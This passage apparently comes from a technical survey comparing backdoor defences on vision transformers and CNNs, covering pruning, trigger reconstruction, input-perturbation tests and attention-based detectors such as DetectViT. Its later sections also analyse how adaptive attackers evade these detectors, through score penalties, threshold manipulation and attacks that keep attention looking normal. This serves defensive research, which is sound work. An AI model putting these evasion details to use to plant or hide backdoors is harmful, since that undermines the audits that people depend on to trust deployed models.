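| PDB | plants a second backdoor that the defender controls | 71.6 | 62.2 | 22.0 |
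| NAD | fine-tunes the network to match the feature maps of a cleaner copy | 68.3 | 61.8 | 20.5 |
| Trap and Replace | replaces the part that holds the backdoor | 55.3 | 53.3 | 17.9 |
| I-BAU | unlearns adversarial perturbations | 39.6 | 38.6 | 25.9 |
| Metasift | selects clean training data | 12.6 | 12.2 | 47.5 |

BadExpert barely lowered the ASR and kept clean accuracy at 82%, so the undefended networks probably have about the same clean accuracy. Compared with that estimate, I-BAU halves accuracy even when there is no backdoor. Metasift does not work on CIFAR-100 but is the best method on ImageNet, which suggests that its settings suit ImageNet but not CIFAR-100.

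A learning rate or pruning threshold chosen for a small ResNet may be unsuitable for a ViT. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably understate how well several defences work. A fairer comparison would tune each defence separately on each network, allow the same loss of clean accuracy in every case, and compare the attack success rates.

Repeated runs would also help, because in ten repeats of BadNets on ResNet-18 with 0.5% poisoning, the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences, although clean accuracy was stable for most.

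### Pruning neurons that stay silent on clean images

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed Fine-Pruning in 2018 on the assumption that a backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons by average activation, deletes those with the lowest averages, and fine-tunes the rest on clean data. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies the method to a model that takes both images and text as input, and picks the largest share of neurons, between 10% and 95%, that can be deleted without lowering performance on clean inputs by more than 2.5%.

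The ranking step depends on the activation function. A silent ReLU neuron outputs 0, the minimum for a ReLU, so silent neurons rank lowest. The MLPs in a ViT use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips to about −0.17 for inputs near −0.75 and returns to 0 for strongly negative ones. A neuron whose input stays near −0.75 therefore ranks below a silent one, and the defender deletes it first. Ranking by absolute activation would fix this.

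It is harder to decide which neurons to prune. A CNN's last convolutional layer is an obvious place because the whole prediction passes through it. In a ViT, the residual connection carries information around every MLP, so deleting MLP neurons leaves other routes open. Three tests on transformers used attacks designed for them, and at least two of them pruned different places:

- Yuan and colleagues found that BadViT's ASR stayed above 85% until they had removed 90% of the neurons.
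- *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) pruned the patch embedding layer of a ViT backdoored with its own attack, WorstViT. Clean accuracy fell faster than the ASR.
- *PASTA* adapted Fine-Pruning to the MLP layers at the end of the ViT.

The WorstViT result is to be expected from pruning the patch embedding, because each of that layer's outputs is one entry of the residual stream in every patch token. Deleting one therefore damages the input to all later layers. The BadViT result is consistent with a backdoor that works mainly through attention, which MLP pruning would not alter.

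None of these tests ran the same attack and the same pruning rule on a CNN. Pruning is also not reliable on CNNs. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) compared a range of pruning defences and found that none had better median performance than plain Fine-Pruning, although four came close.

### Batch normalization as a record of the training data

Several newer pruning methods rely on batch normalization, a layer found in most modern CNNs. For each channel $k$, it computes

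$$\hat a_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{a_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} + \beta_k ,$$

where $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are learned and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, which the network stores during training. If the training data contained poisoned images, the stored numbers include their effect.

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images but averages 10 on triggered ones, and 10% of the training images carry the trigger. The batch normalisation layer then stores a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. A defender who measures the channel on clean images gets 0 and 1 instead. BNP prunes channels that show this kind of mismatch.

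In this example, replacing the stored statistics with the clean ones would raise the normalised response to the trigger from 2.8 to 10, before the learned scaling, so the backdoor would remain. The statistics are useful mainly for showing which channels to delete.

A ViT uses layer normalization, which computes the mean and standard deviation from the 768 entries of each token. It stores no averages over the training data that a defender could reset or compare with clean measurements. *BackdoorBench* notes that the defences BNP, EP and ANP need information from batch normalization layers.

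Some CNNs also lack the batch normalization that ANP and EP rely on. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) could not apply either method to a VGG19 without batch normalization, and ConvNeXt uses layer normalization. A benchmark that applies these methods to ResNet but not to ViT therefore compares normalization layers as much as architectures.

ANP is the easiest of the three to adapt. It attaches a mask to each neuron, perturbs the neurons to cause as many errors on clean images as possible, and deletes the neurons most sensitive to the perturbation. Its implementations usually put the masks on the batch normalization parameters, but masks on MLP neurons serve the same purpose.

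*PASTA* tested pruning against its own attack on a ViT-Tiny trained on CIFAR-10. Pruning lowered the attack success rate and clean accuracy together, with a severe loss of clean accuracy. The paper concludes that the backdoor and the clean task use the same neurons. However, *PASTA*'s attacker alternates between optimising the trigger and training the model, which could also produce such overlap in a CNN.

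ANP's benchmark results may also be too good. According to *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, *BackdoorBench* by default chooses ANP's pruning threshold by searching for the best value on the test data, which a real defender could not do. This matters because changing the threshold strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy on the ResNet-18 variant.

### Channels that amplify too much

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) needs no data. A channel's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change for a given change in its input. CLP approximates this constant by the largest singular value of the channel's weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It then prunes channels whose value exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that a small trigger needs strong amplification to change the prediction.

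For a hidden neuron in a ViT's MLP, the corresponding number is the length of its weight vector. Rotations of the residual stream make the vector's individual entries meaningless but don't change its length, so a defender could compute it. However, this length doesn't measure amplification by attention. If a trigger patch's share of the [CLS] token's attention rises from 0.5% to 94%, as in the earlier softmax calculation, its contribution grows more than 180-fold even if no row of weights is unusually large.

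### Fine-tuning a network that already fits the data

Fine-tuning on clean images needs no channels or normalization statistics, so it runs on any network, but it may hardly change the weights. *BackdoorBench* studied this on the ResNet-18 variant under an attack that leaves poisoned images correctly labelled. At 5% poisoning, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly, and fine-tuning barely changed its activations. At 10%, it classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the activations much more and largely removed the backdoor.

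Fine-tuning might do worse on transformers in these benchmarks because a pre-trained ViT fits small datasets almost perfectly, so clean images produce small errors and change its weights only slightly. If so, the cause is pre-training, and a backdoor in a ResNet with the same pre-training should be just as hard to remove by fine-tuning.

Methods that force larger changes should help in that case. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* found that only two of the fine-tuning defences it tested, FT-SAM and SAU, beat plain fine-tuning. FT-SAM computes each update after moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, which keeps the updates from vanishing. SAU generates adversarial examples and trains the network to resist them. Neither depends on convolution, so both are natural candidates for ViTs.

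### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, works backwards from the predictions. For each class $c$, it searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that turn clean images into class $c$ while changing as few pixels as possible:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x \text{CE}\big(f(x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m),\, c\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

If one class needs a far smaller mask than the others, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor targeting that class. The search for these masks requires only gradients, so it runs on a ViT without modification.

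On BadViT's model, Yuan and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse flagged a backdoor but identified the wrong target class, and that its masks followed the patch grid. The grid pattern makes sense because each 16 by 16 patch passes through the embedding separately, whereas a CNN's filters overlap the borders between patches. Once changing part of a patch produces a useful token, changing more of that patch strengthens the token, while changing a pixel across the border affects a different one.

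The defence may identify the wrong class because a single optimised patch can easily mislead a clean ViT, as Lovisotto and colleagues showed. Another class may happen to have a smaller adversarial mask than the backdoor's target. The defender would still have reason to distrust the model, but training it to ignore the reconstructed trigger would repair the wrong class and leave the real backdoor in place.

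*One Pixel is All I Need* reports that Neural Cleanse failed to reconstruct WorstViT's trigger or detect the backdoor, with or without a constraint on the mask. The test used smaller downstream tasks because searching over ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes a lot of computation.

Architecture had a smaller effect in tests on ordinary attacks. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and tried to identify them with Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, Unicorn and BAN. The detectors did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. They caught successful BadNets attacks across different models but missed Narcissus, an attack that uses correctly labelled poison. The choice of attack therefore seems to matter more for trigger reconstruction than the choice of network.

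### Testing images by brightening or blending them

SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors, cuts them off at the maximum brightness, and counts how often the prediction stays the same:

$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbf{1}\{F(\text{clip}(n x)) = F(x)\}.$$

Brightening soon ruins most photographs, but a white square stays white. Triggered images should therefore keep their label more often, whatever the architecture.

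*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) tested this on a pre-trained ViT-Tiny fine-tuned for 50 epochs on data with a 10% BadNets poisoning rate. The AUC for separating poisoned from clean images was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and 0.92 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The paper's improved version of the method reached 0.98 to 0.999. These results are the clearest counterexample to the claim that general defences fail on ViTs, though they cover only one attack.

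*One Pixel is All I Need*, by contrast, found almost no difference between clean and triggered images under SCALE-UP at any threshold. Both results could hold if the triggers respond differently to brightening. A trigger with mid-range colours turns white or changes hue when its pixel values are multiplied, and may no longer activate the backdoor. Running both attacks on a ResNet and a ViT would show whether architecture contributes to the difference.

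STRIP blends each incoming image with many clean ones and measures the entropy of the model's predictions. A strong trigger should survive blending, so the model keeps confidently predicting the target class and the entropy is low. On ImageNet, Subramanya and colleagues found that entropy separated clean and triggered images poorly for several architectures, so the failure was not specific to transformers. Weak attacks could be the reason, because in the paper's frozen-backbone experiments many triggered images were not classified as the target class even without blending, and STRIP would not be expected to flag those.

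### Unlearning while a transformer is being fine-tuned

Some defences try to stop the backdoor from forming during training. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), from 2021, relies on networks usually learning a trigger faster than they learn objects. It sets aside the training images whose loss falls fastest and later trains the network to raise its loss on them, a step called unlearning.

ABL depends on isolating the poisoned images. In one *BackdoorBench* experiment on CIFAR-10, in which the poisoned images were correctly labelled, ABL isolated 500 images. At 10% poisoning all 500 were poisoned, but at 5% none were, so the unlearning step trained the network to forget clean images.

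*Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (2024) adapts this idea to the fine-tuning of ViTs. A second, small and shallow ViT flags images that look poisoned. Fine-tuning of the main model alternates between learning the images that seem clean and unlearning the suspicious ones. The small model works as a filter because it can learn a simple trigger but has little capacity for learning objects. The paper reports high clean accuracy and effective protection on complicated real-world datasets, and suggests that the framework will work with many other architectures.

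The filter may miss triggers that only a larger model can learn. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a 1% BadNets attack worked on ViT-Base but not on ViT-Tiny. If the small filter behaves like ViT-Tiny, it would pass the poisoned images on to the main model as clean. The filter is trained differently from the models in those experiments, so this may not happen, but a defender could check by training filters of several sizes and comparing which images they flag. The blended picture at a 2% ratio, which DeiT failed to learn in one epoch, would be a harder test than a white square.

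## Detectors that read attention weights, and attackers who know them

A vision transformer computes attention weights for every image it classifies, so a defender with access to the model can look for a trigger in those weights without masking the image or classifying it again. Detectors that do this differ mainly in the statistic they compute.

### The entropy of attention

The simplest statistic measures how concentrated the attention is. If the weights on $N$ image patches are $p_1, \dots, p_N$ and add up to 1, their Shannon entropy is

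$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

Attention spread evenly over $m$ patches has an entropy of $\ln m$. With 576 patches, the entropy can reach 6.4, and it drops to 1.4 if all the attention is spread evenly over a four-patch trigger.

*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* uses this drop to find poisoned examples in the training data of models that accept images and text. In some layers, the entropies of the training examples form two groups, high for clean images and low for poisoned ones. The method fits two bell curves to the entropies in each layer and uses only the layers where the curves are far enough apart. It needs enough poisoned examples to form a group, so it suits a training set better than a single incoming image.

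Detectors that rely on attention entropy miss distributed triggers. *TCAP* (2026) explains why with an idealised model in which all attention goes to the region the trigger covers. A trigger picture blended into a photograph covers the whole image, so attention to it can have as high an entropy as attention to an ordinary photograph. *TCAP* therefore measures how much the heads differ in their distribution of attention in the deeper layers.

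*EntropyScan* (2026) uses attention entropy to assess whole models instead of single images. It first removes the effect of how attention is split between image and text, then computes the Tsallis entropy, $(1 - \sum_i p_i^q)/(q-1)$, where $q$ sets how much small weights count. It averages the result over heads and answer-generation steps, and compares backdoored with benign models layer by layer.

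A result on text models suggests that detecting a backdoor from attention weights could be difficult without the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* compared the average attention entropy of clean and backdoored models on clean text and found no consistent difference, even when the attacker had trained the heads to focus on the trigger. The test averaged over all heads and used only 80 random samples, so it could have missed a change in a few heads or one layer.

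### Comparing the heads with each other

Huang and colleagues designed DetectViT for single images at test time. They describe two ways in which a trigger changes the [CLS] token's attention. In complete capture, a conspicuous patch trigger draws nearly all heads of a layer to the same place. In partial capture, a faint trigger spread over the image affects the heads unevenly, so that some attend to almost every patch and others to only a few. (They call both "hijacking".)

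Let $a^{\ell h}$ be the weights that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the image patches, rescaled to add up to 1. The first score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of heads, and the second is the variance of the heads' entropies. Both use the layer with the highest value:

$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_\ell \; \underset{h<h'}{\text{mean}} \; \frac{a^{\ell h}\cdot a^{\ell h'}}{\lVert a^{\ell h}\rVert\,\lVert a^{\ell h'}\rVert}, \qquad S_{\text{var}} = \max_\ell \; \text{Var}_h\, H(a^{\ell h}).$$

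The table shows this calculation for one layer with four heads and four patches. Each cell lists a head's attention to the four patches in percent.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Similarity | Entropy variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 70, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 70, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 70 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Patch trigger in the fourth patch | 10, 10, 10, 70 | 10, 10, 10, 70 | 10, 10, 10, 70 | 10, 10, 10, 70 | 1.00 | 0 |
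| Blended trigger | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 97, 1, 1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The patch trigger leaves every head's entropy at 0.94, so it can be detected only from the similarity. Under the blended trigger, the entropy is 1.39 for each of the first two heads and 0.17 for each of the others. The average, 0.78, is not far below the clean value, so averaging entropy over heads can hide a partial capture.

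Real heads agree much more on clean images than the heads in this example do. For three backdoored models, the average similarity in the layer where it peaked was 0.84 to 0.93 on clean images and 0.98 to 1.00 on triggered images. For the model with a distributed trigger, the entropy variance peaked at 1.04 on clean images and 2.26 on triggered images.

Values this close to 1 are strong evidence that the trigger captures every head. The CLIP model with the BadCLIP backdoor has 12 heads per layer, which form 66 pairs, and their average score was 0.998. If one head attended to an unrelated region, its 11 pairs would score about 0, and the average could not exceed about 0.83. Language models seem to behave differently, since *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that triggers give only certain heads highly consistent attention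 patterns.

### Setting the threshold

The defender runs the suspect model on 64 to 128 clean images from any source and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each score. The detector flags a new image if either score exceeds its threshold $\tau = \mu + 3\sigma$. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, each score should exceed its threshold on about 0.13% of clean images, so the detector should flag no more than 0.27% of them.

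The measured false alarm rates are mostly higher and depend on the calibration images. Huang and colleagues used iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals by default and compared seven sources in total. The table shows the results with 128 calibration images.

| False alarms (%) | iNaturalist | Median of seven sources | Highest of seven sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 1.58 | 2.94 | 9.39 |
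| TrojViT | 5.94 | 6.47 | 13.73 |
| BadCLIP | 0.17 | 6.34 | 8.52 |
| BadVision | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.84 |

The abstract's most impressive number, 0.17% for BadCLIP, is thus a best case, and the second-lowest rate for that attack was 2.65%. The share of triggered images detected hardly depended on the source, and it was 100% for BadViT and BadCLIP with all seven sources.

The similarity score alone caused false alarms on 4.22% of the clean test images for TrojViT, although no more than 0.91% of the clean test scores in any of the four models were over three standard deviations from their own mean. The calibration images must therefore have had lower or less varied scores than the test images, and this mismatch is a bigger problem than the shape of the distribution. TinyImageNet pictures are only 64 pixels wide before enlargement, which may make the heads agree more than they do on sharp photographs.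 Calibrating on images similar to the expected inputs would probably help more than changing the threshold formula. Replacing the three-sigma rule with the 99th percentile raised the false alarm rate for three of the four attacks.

A cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the similarity score can flag something only if its threshold is below 1. If the clean mean is 0.93, this requires $\sigma$ to be less than about 0.023.

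### Results on nine attacks

The main experiments cover four attacks, and the appendix adds five more.

| Attack | Model | Detected / false alarms (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT-T | 100 / 1.58 | 1.00 |
| TrojViT | DeiT-S | 90.80 / 5.94 | 0.95 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ViT-Base | 100 / 0.17 | 1.00 |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5, a captioning model | 96.00 / 3.00 | 0.99 |
| BadEncoder | ViT-Tiny | 99.37 / 5.33 | 0.99 |
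| DRUPE | ViT-Tiny | 95.57 / 4.42 | 0.99 |
| Low-Frequency | ViT-Small | 93.40 / 7.11 | 0.97 |
| Label-Consistent | ViT-Small | 94.00 / 6.52 | 0.97 |
| Blended-Optimized | CLIP, ViT-Base | 99.08 / 0.64 | 1.00 |

Doan's detector and BackdoorIDS each missed at least one attack completely or almost completely, while DetectViT had no such failure. DetectViT took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per image, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for Doan's detector, because it needs one pass through the model. This assumes that the software returns the attention weights, which the fastest attention routines do not.

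Even so, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when triggers are rare. The TrojViT test had 500 triggered and 9,500 clean images, so the detector raised 454 correct alarms and about 560 false ones.

DeDe, a baseline that tries to reconstruct each image from its embedding, detected none of the low-frequency triggers and had an AUC of 0.00. It therefore ranked practically every triggered image as less suspicious than every clean one, so the embedding contained a strong signal, and reversing the score would have given a nearly perfect detector. This casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' suggestion that these triggers leave the embedding almost unchanged, because DeDe would then perform at chance, with an AUC of about 0.5.

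The choice of attacks favours DetectViT in one respect. BadViT and BadCLIP both use optimised triggers that align with the patch grid. BadViT's trigger fills the top left image patch. BadCLIP's is a 32-pixel square in the centre of a 224-pixel image, and the model's patches are also 32 pixels wide, so it fills one of the 49 patches. The nine attacks don't include WaNet or an ordinary BadNets square on a fine-tuned classifier. The BadNets square would be a harder test, because Yuan and colleagues found that a white square across four patches hardly changed the averaged attention map.

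### What each score catches

| Detected / false alarms (%) | Similarity score only | Variance score only |
|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100 / 0.5 | 80.4 / 1.1 |
| TrojViT | 90.4 / 4.2 | 44.2 / 1.8 |
| BadCLIP | 100 / 0.02 | 89.5 / 0.2 |
| BadVision | 0 / 0 | 96 / 3 |

The similarity score alone is enough to detect the three patch attacks, and only the variance score detects BadVision, whose faint trigger covers the whole image. But the variance score also detected most of the BadViT and BadCLIP triggers, so it is not specific to distributed triggers. DRUPE is a patch attack, but the variance score detected it almost alone. DRUPE's training objective makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble those of clean ones, which apparently reduced the agreement between heads and made their concentration more uneven.

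Huang and colleagues attribute the zero detection rate on BadVision to a trigger too faint to bring the heads together. But the similarity score also flagged none of the 1,900 clean images, and a threshold above 1 would produce both results. The model is a large CLIP encoder, and if its heads already agree on most clean images, the similarity score could not detect any trigger in it. Reporting the threshold would settle this.

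### Training against the scores

A detector that catches existing attacks may fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Huang and colleagues added a penalty on one or both scores to the attacker's training objective. The last column of the table gives the share of triggered images on which the attack succeeds and escapes detection, which is what the attacker cares about. It is calculated from the other columns, assuming that the detection rate and the ASR refer to the same images.

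| Attack | Penalty on | Detected (%) | ASR (%) | Clean performance | Successful and undetected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | none | 100 | 100 | 83.0 | 0 |
| | similarity | 100 | 99.8 | 81.7 | 0 |
| | both | 100 | 100 | 40.7 | 0 |
| BadCLIP | none | 100 | 99.99 | 61.4 | 0 |
| | similarity | 100 | 99.96 | 61.1 | 0 |
| | both | 0.3 | 14.9 | 61.4 | about 15 |
| BadVision | none | 96 | 99 | 85.4 | 3 to 4 |
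| | variance | 0 | 35 | 85.2 | 35 |
| | both | 0 | 11 | 83.0 | 11 |
| TrojViT | none, similarity or both | 90.8 | 100 | 85.2 | 9.2 |

Clean performance is accuracy in percent, except for BadVision, where it is a score for caption quality.

The paper calls the two signals "unavoidable fingerprints" of backdoors in ViTs and concludes that an attacker cannot suppress them without destroying the attack. The BadVision results contradict this. A penalty on the variance score lowered the ASR from 99% to 35%, but the detector no longer caught any triggered image, and the captions were practically as good as before. The rate of undetected success therefore rose about tenfold. The 35% comes from only 100 triggered images, but its standard error of about 5 points is too small to affect this conclusion. BadCLIP's rate of undetected success also rose, from 0 to about 15%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

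BadViT provides the strongest evidence for the claim. When the attacker penalised only the similarity, the variance rose and revealed the trigger. Penalising both scores halved the model's accuracy, and the detector still caught every triggered image. But BadViT's trigger is optimised to attract as much attention as possible, which the penalty discourages, so a more capable attacker trying to evade detection would start from a different trigger.

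The TrojViT rows are identical because the attack changes only the classification head, while the detector reads attention from the encoder. A penalty during training therefore can't change that attention, so this was not a test of adaptation. The attacker could instead include the penalty when optimising the trigger's pixels. TrojViT also shows that DetectViT doesn't detect backdoors as such, since the encoder is untampered. As Huang and colleagues note, the signals should respond to anything that disturbs attention in this way, including adversarial examples.

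The experiments give one result for each combination of attack and penalty. A different penalty strength might give the attacker a better compromise, since the attacker only has to keep the scores below the thresholds, not minimise them. The attacker can also influence the thresholds, because the defender calibrates them on the attacker's model. If the attacker trains the model so that its heads agree more, or less predictably, on clean images, $\mu + 3\sigma$ rises for the similarity score and may exceed 1. The penalties in the table do not test this.

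### Attacks that already keep attention close to normal

The appendix omits PASTA and AIBA, two attacks designed to keep attention maps looking normal. Huang and colleagues cite AIBA but did not test it. The appendix also omits MEGATRON, in which the attacker raises the importance of the area around the trigger instead of hiding it. Gong and colleagues tested MEGATRON against five defences, none of which compares attention heads.

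Wang and colleagues measured how much AIBA changes attention by adding up the absolute differences between the attention maps of clean and triggered images over all patches. On DeiT-Base, the total was 0.078 for AIBA and 0.417 for BadViT, at nearly the same ASR. If each map adds up to 1, AIBA moved about 4% of the attention to other patches and BadViT about 21%. WaNet changed attention even less, with a total of 0.011, although its attacker did not try to control attention.

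Small changes in a combined attention map don't guarantee a low DetectViT score. In the four-head example, the heads' average on the clean image is 25% for each patch. If all four heads spread their attention evenly, the average stays the same, but their similarity rises from 0.31 to 1. The attention maps published for *PASTA* average over heads, so individual heads could still converge or diverge without the maps showing it. AIBA may be harder to detect, because it places its faint trigger on the 24 patches that already get the most attention. If those include the patches each head attends to most, the trigger need not shift any head's attention. Running DetectViT on models with these two backdoors would be a harder test of its claims than penalising BadViT.

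### Models without a [CLS] token

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DetectViT cannot detect backdoors triggered by a natural feature of unusual images instead of an added pattern, and that it may not work on architectures without a [CLS] token, such as Swin.

The second limit may be easier to overcome than it looks. LLaVA-1.5 discards its image encoder's [CLS] token and passes only the patch tokens to the language model, yet the [CLS] token's attention still revealed BadVision's trigger. The token therefore has to respond to the trigger but doesn't have to contribute to the decision. For Swin, a defender could measure how much attention each patch receives from the other patches in its window, and compare heads using that measure.

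A CNN has no attention heads, but the channels of its final feature map are the closest equivalent, since each one also shows where in the image it responds. One could rescale each channel to add up to 1 over the 49 positions and compare channels as DetectViT compares heads. But a trigger that attracts a head also draws it away from the object, whereas a CNN's channels for the object can keep responding. If a trigger raises 12 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 channels, both channels change in only 66 of the 2.1 million pairs, and the average similarity hardly moves.

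Checking whether the evidence for the predicted class is concentrated in a few cells is not a promising substitute either, because a small trigger in the corner affects about eight cells by the earlier estimate, and an ordinary object may fill only a few more.

Activation size is a better candidate, because a small trigger has to produce unusually large values to survive average pooling. A defender could record each channel's maximum on clean images, then count the channels whose maximum in a new image is more than three standard deviations above the clean mean. If the maxima followed a bell curve, about 3 of 2,048 channels would exceed this threshold by chance, and 12 more would stand out. A distributed trigger would show up in the channels' averages instead of their maxima. The attacker could respond by spreading the effect over more channels, with a smaller increase in each.

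Detectors can also use the embedding. BackdoorIDS works on CNN encoders too, so the jump under masking, which Huang and colleagues attribute to attention, only requires the trigger to dominate the embedding.

CLIP's ResNet-50 would allow a direct comparison because it processes the image with convolutions but replaces the final average pooling with multi-head attention, to which both DetectViT scores apply unchanged. If a BadCLIP trigger made those heads converge as it does in the ViT, attention pooling would be enough to produce the signal. If the attack succeeded without making them converge, complete capture would depend on the attention in the earlier layers.
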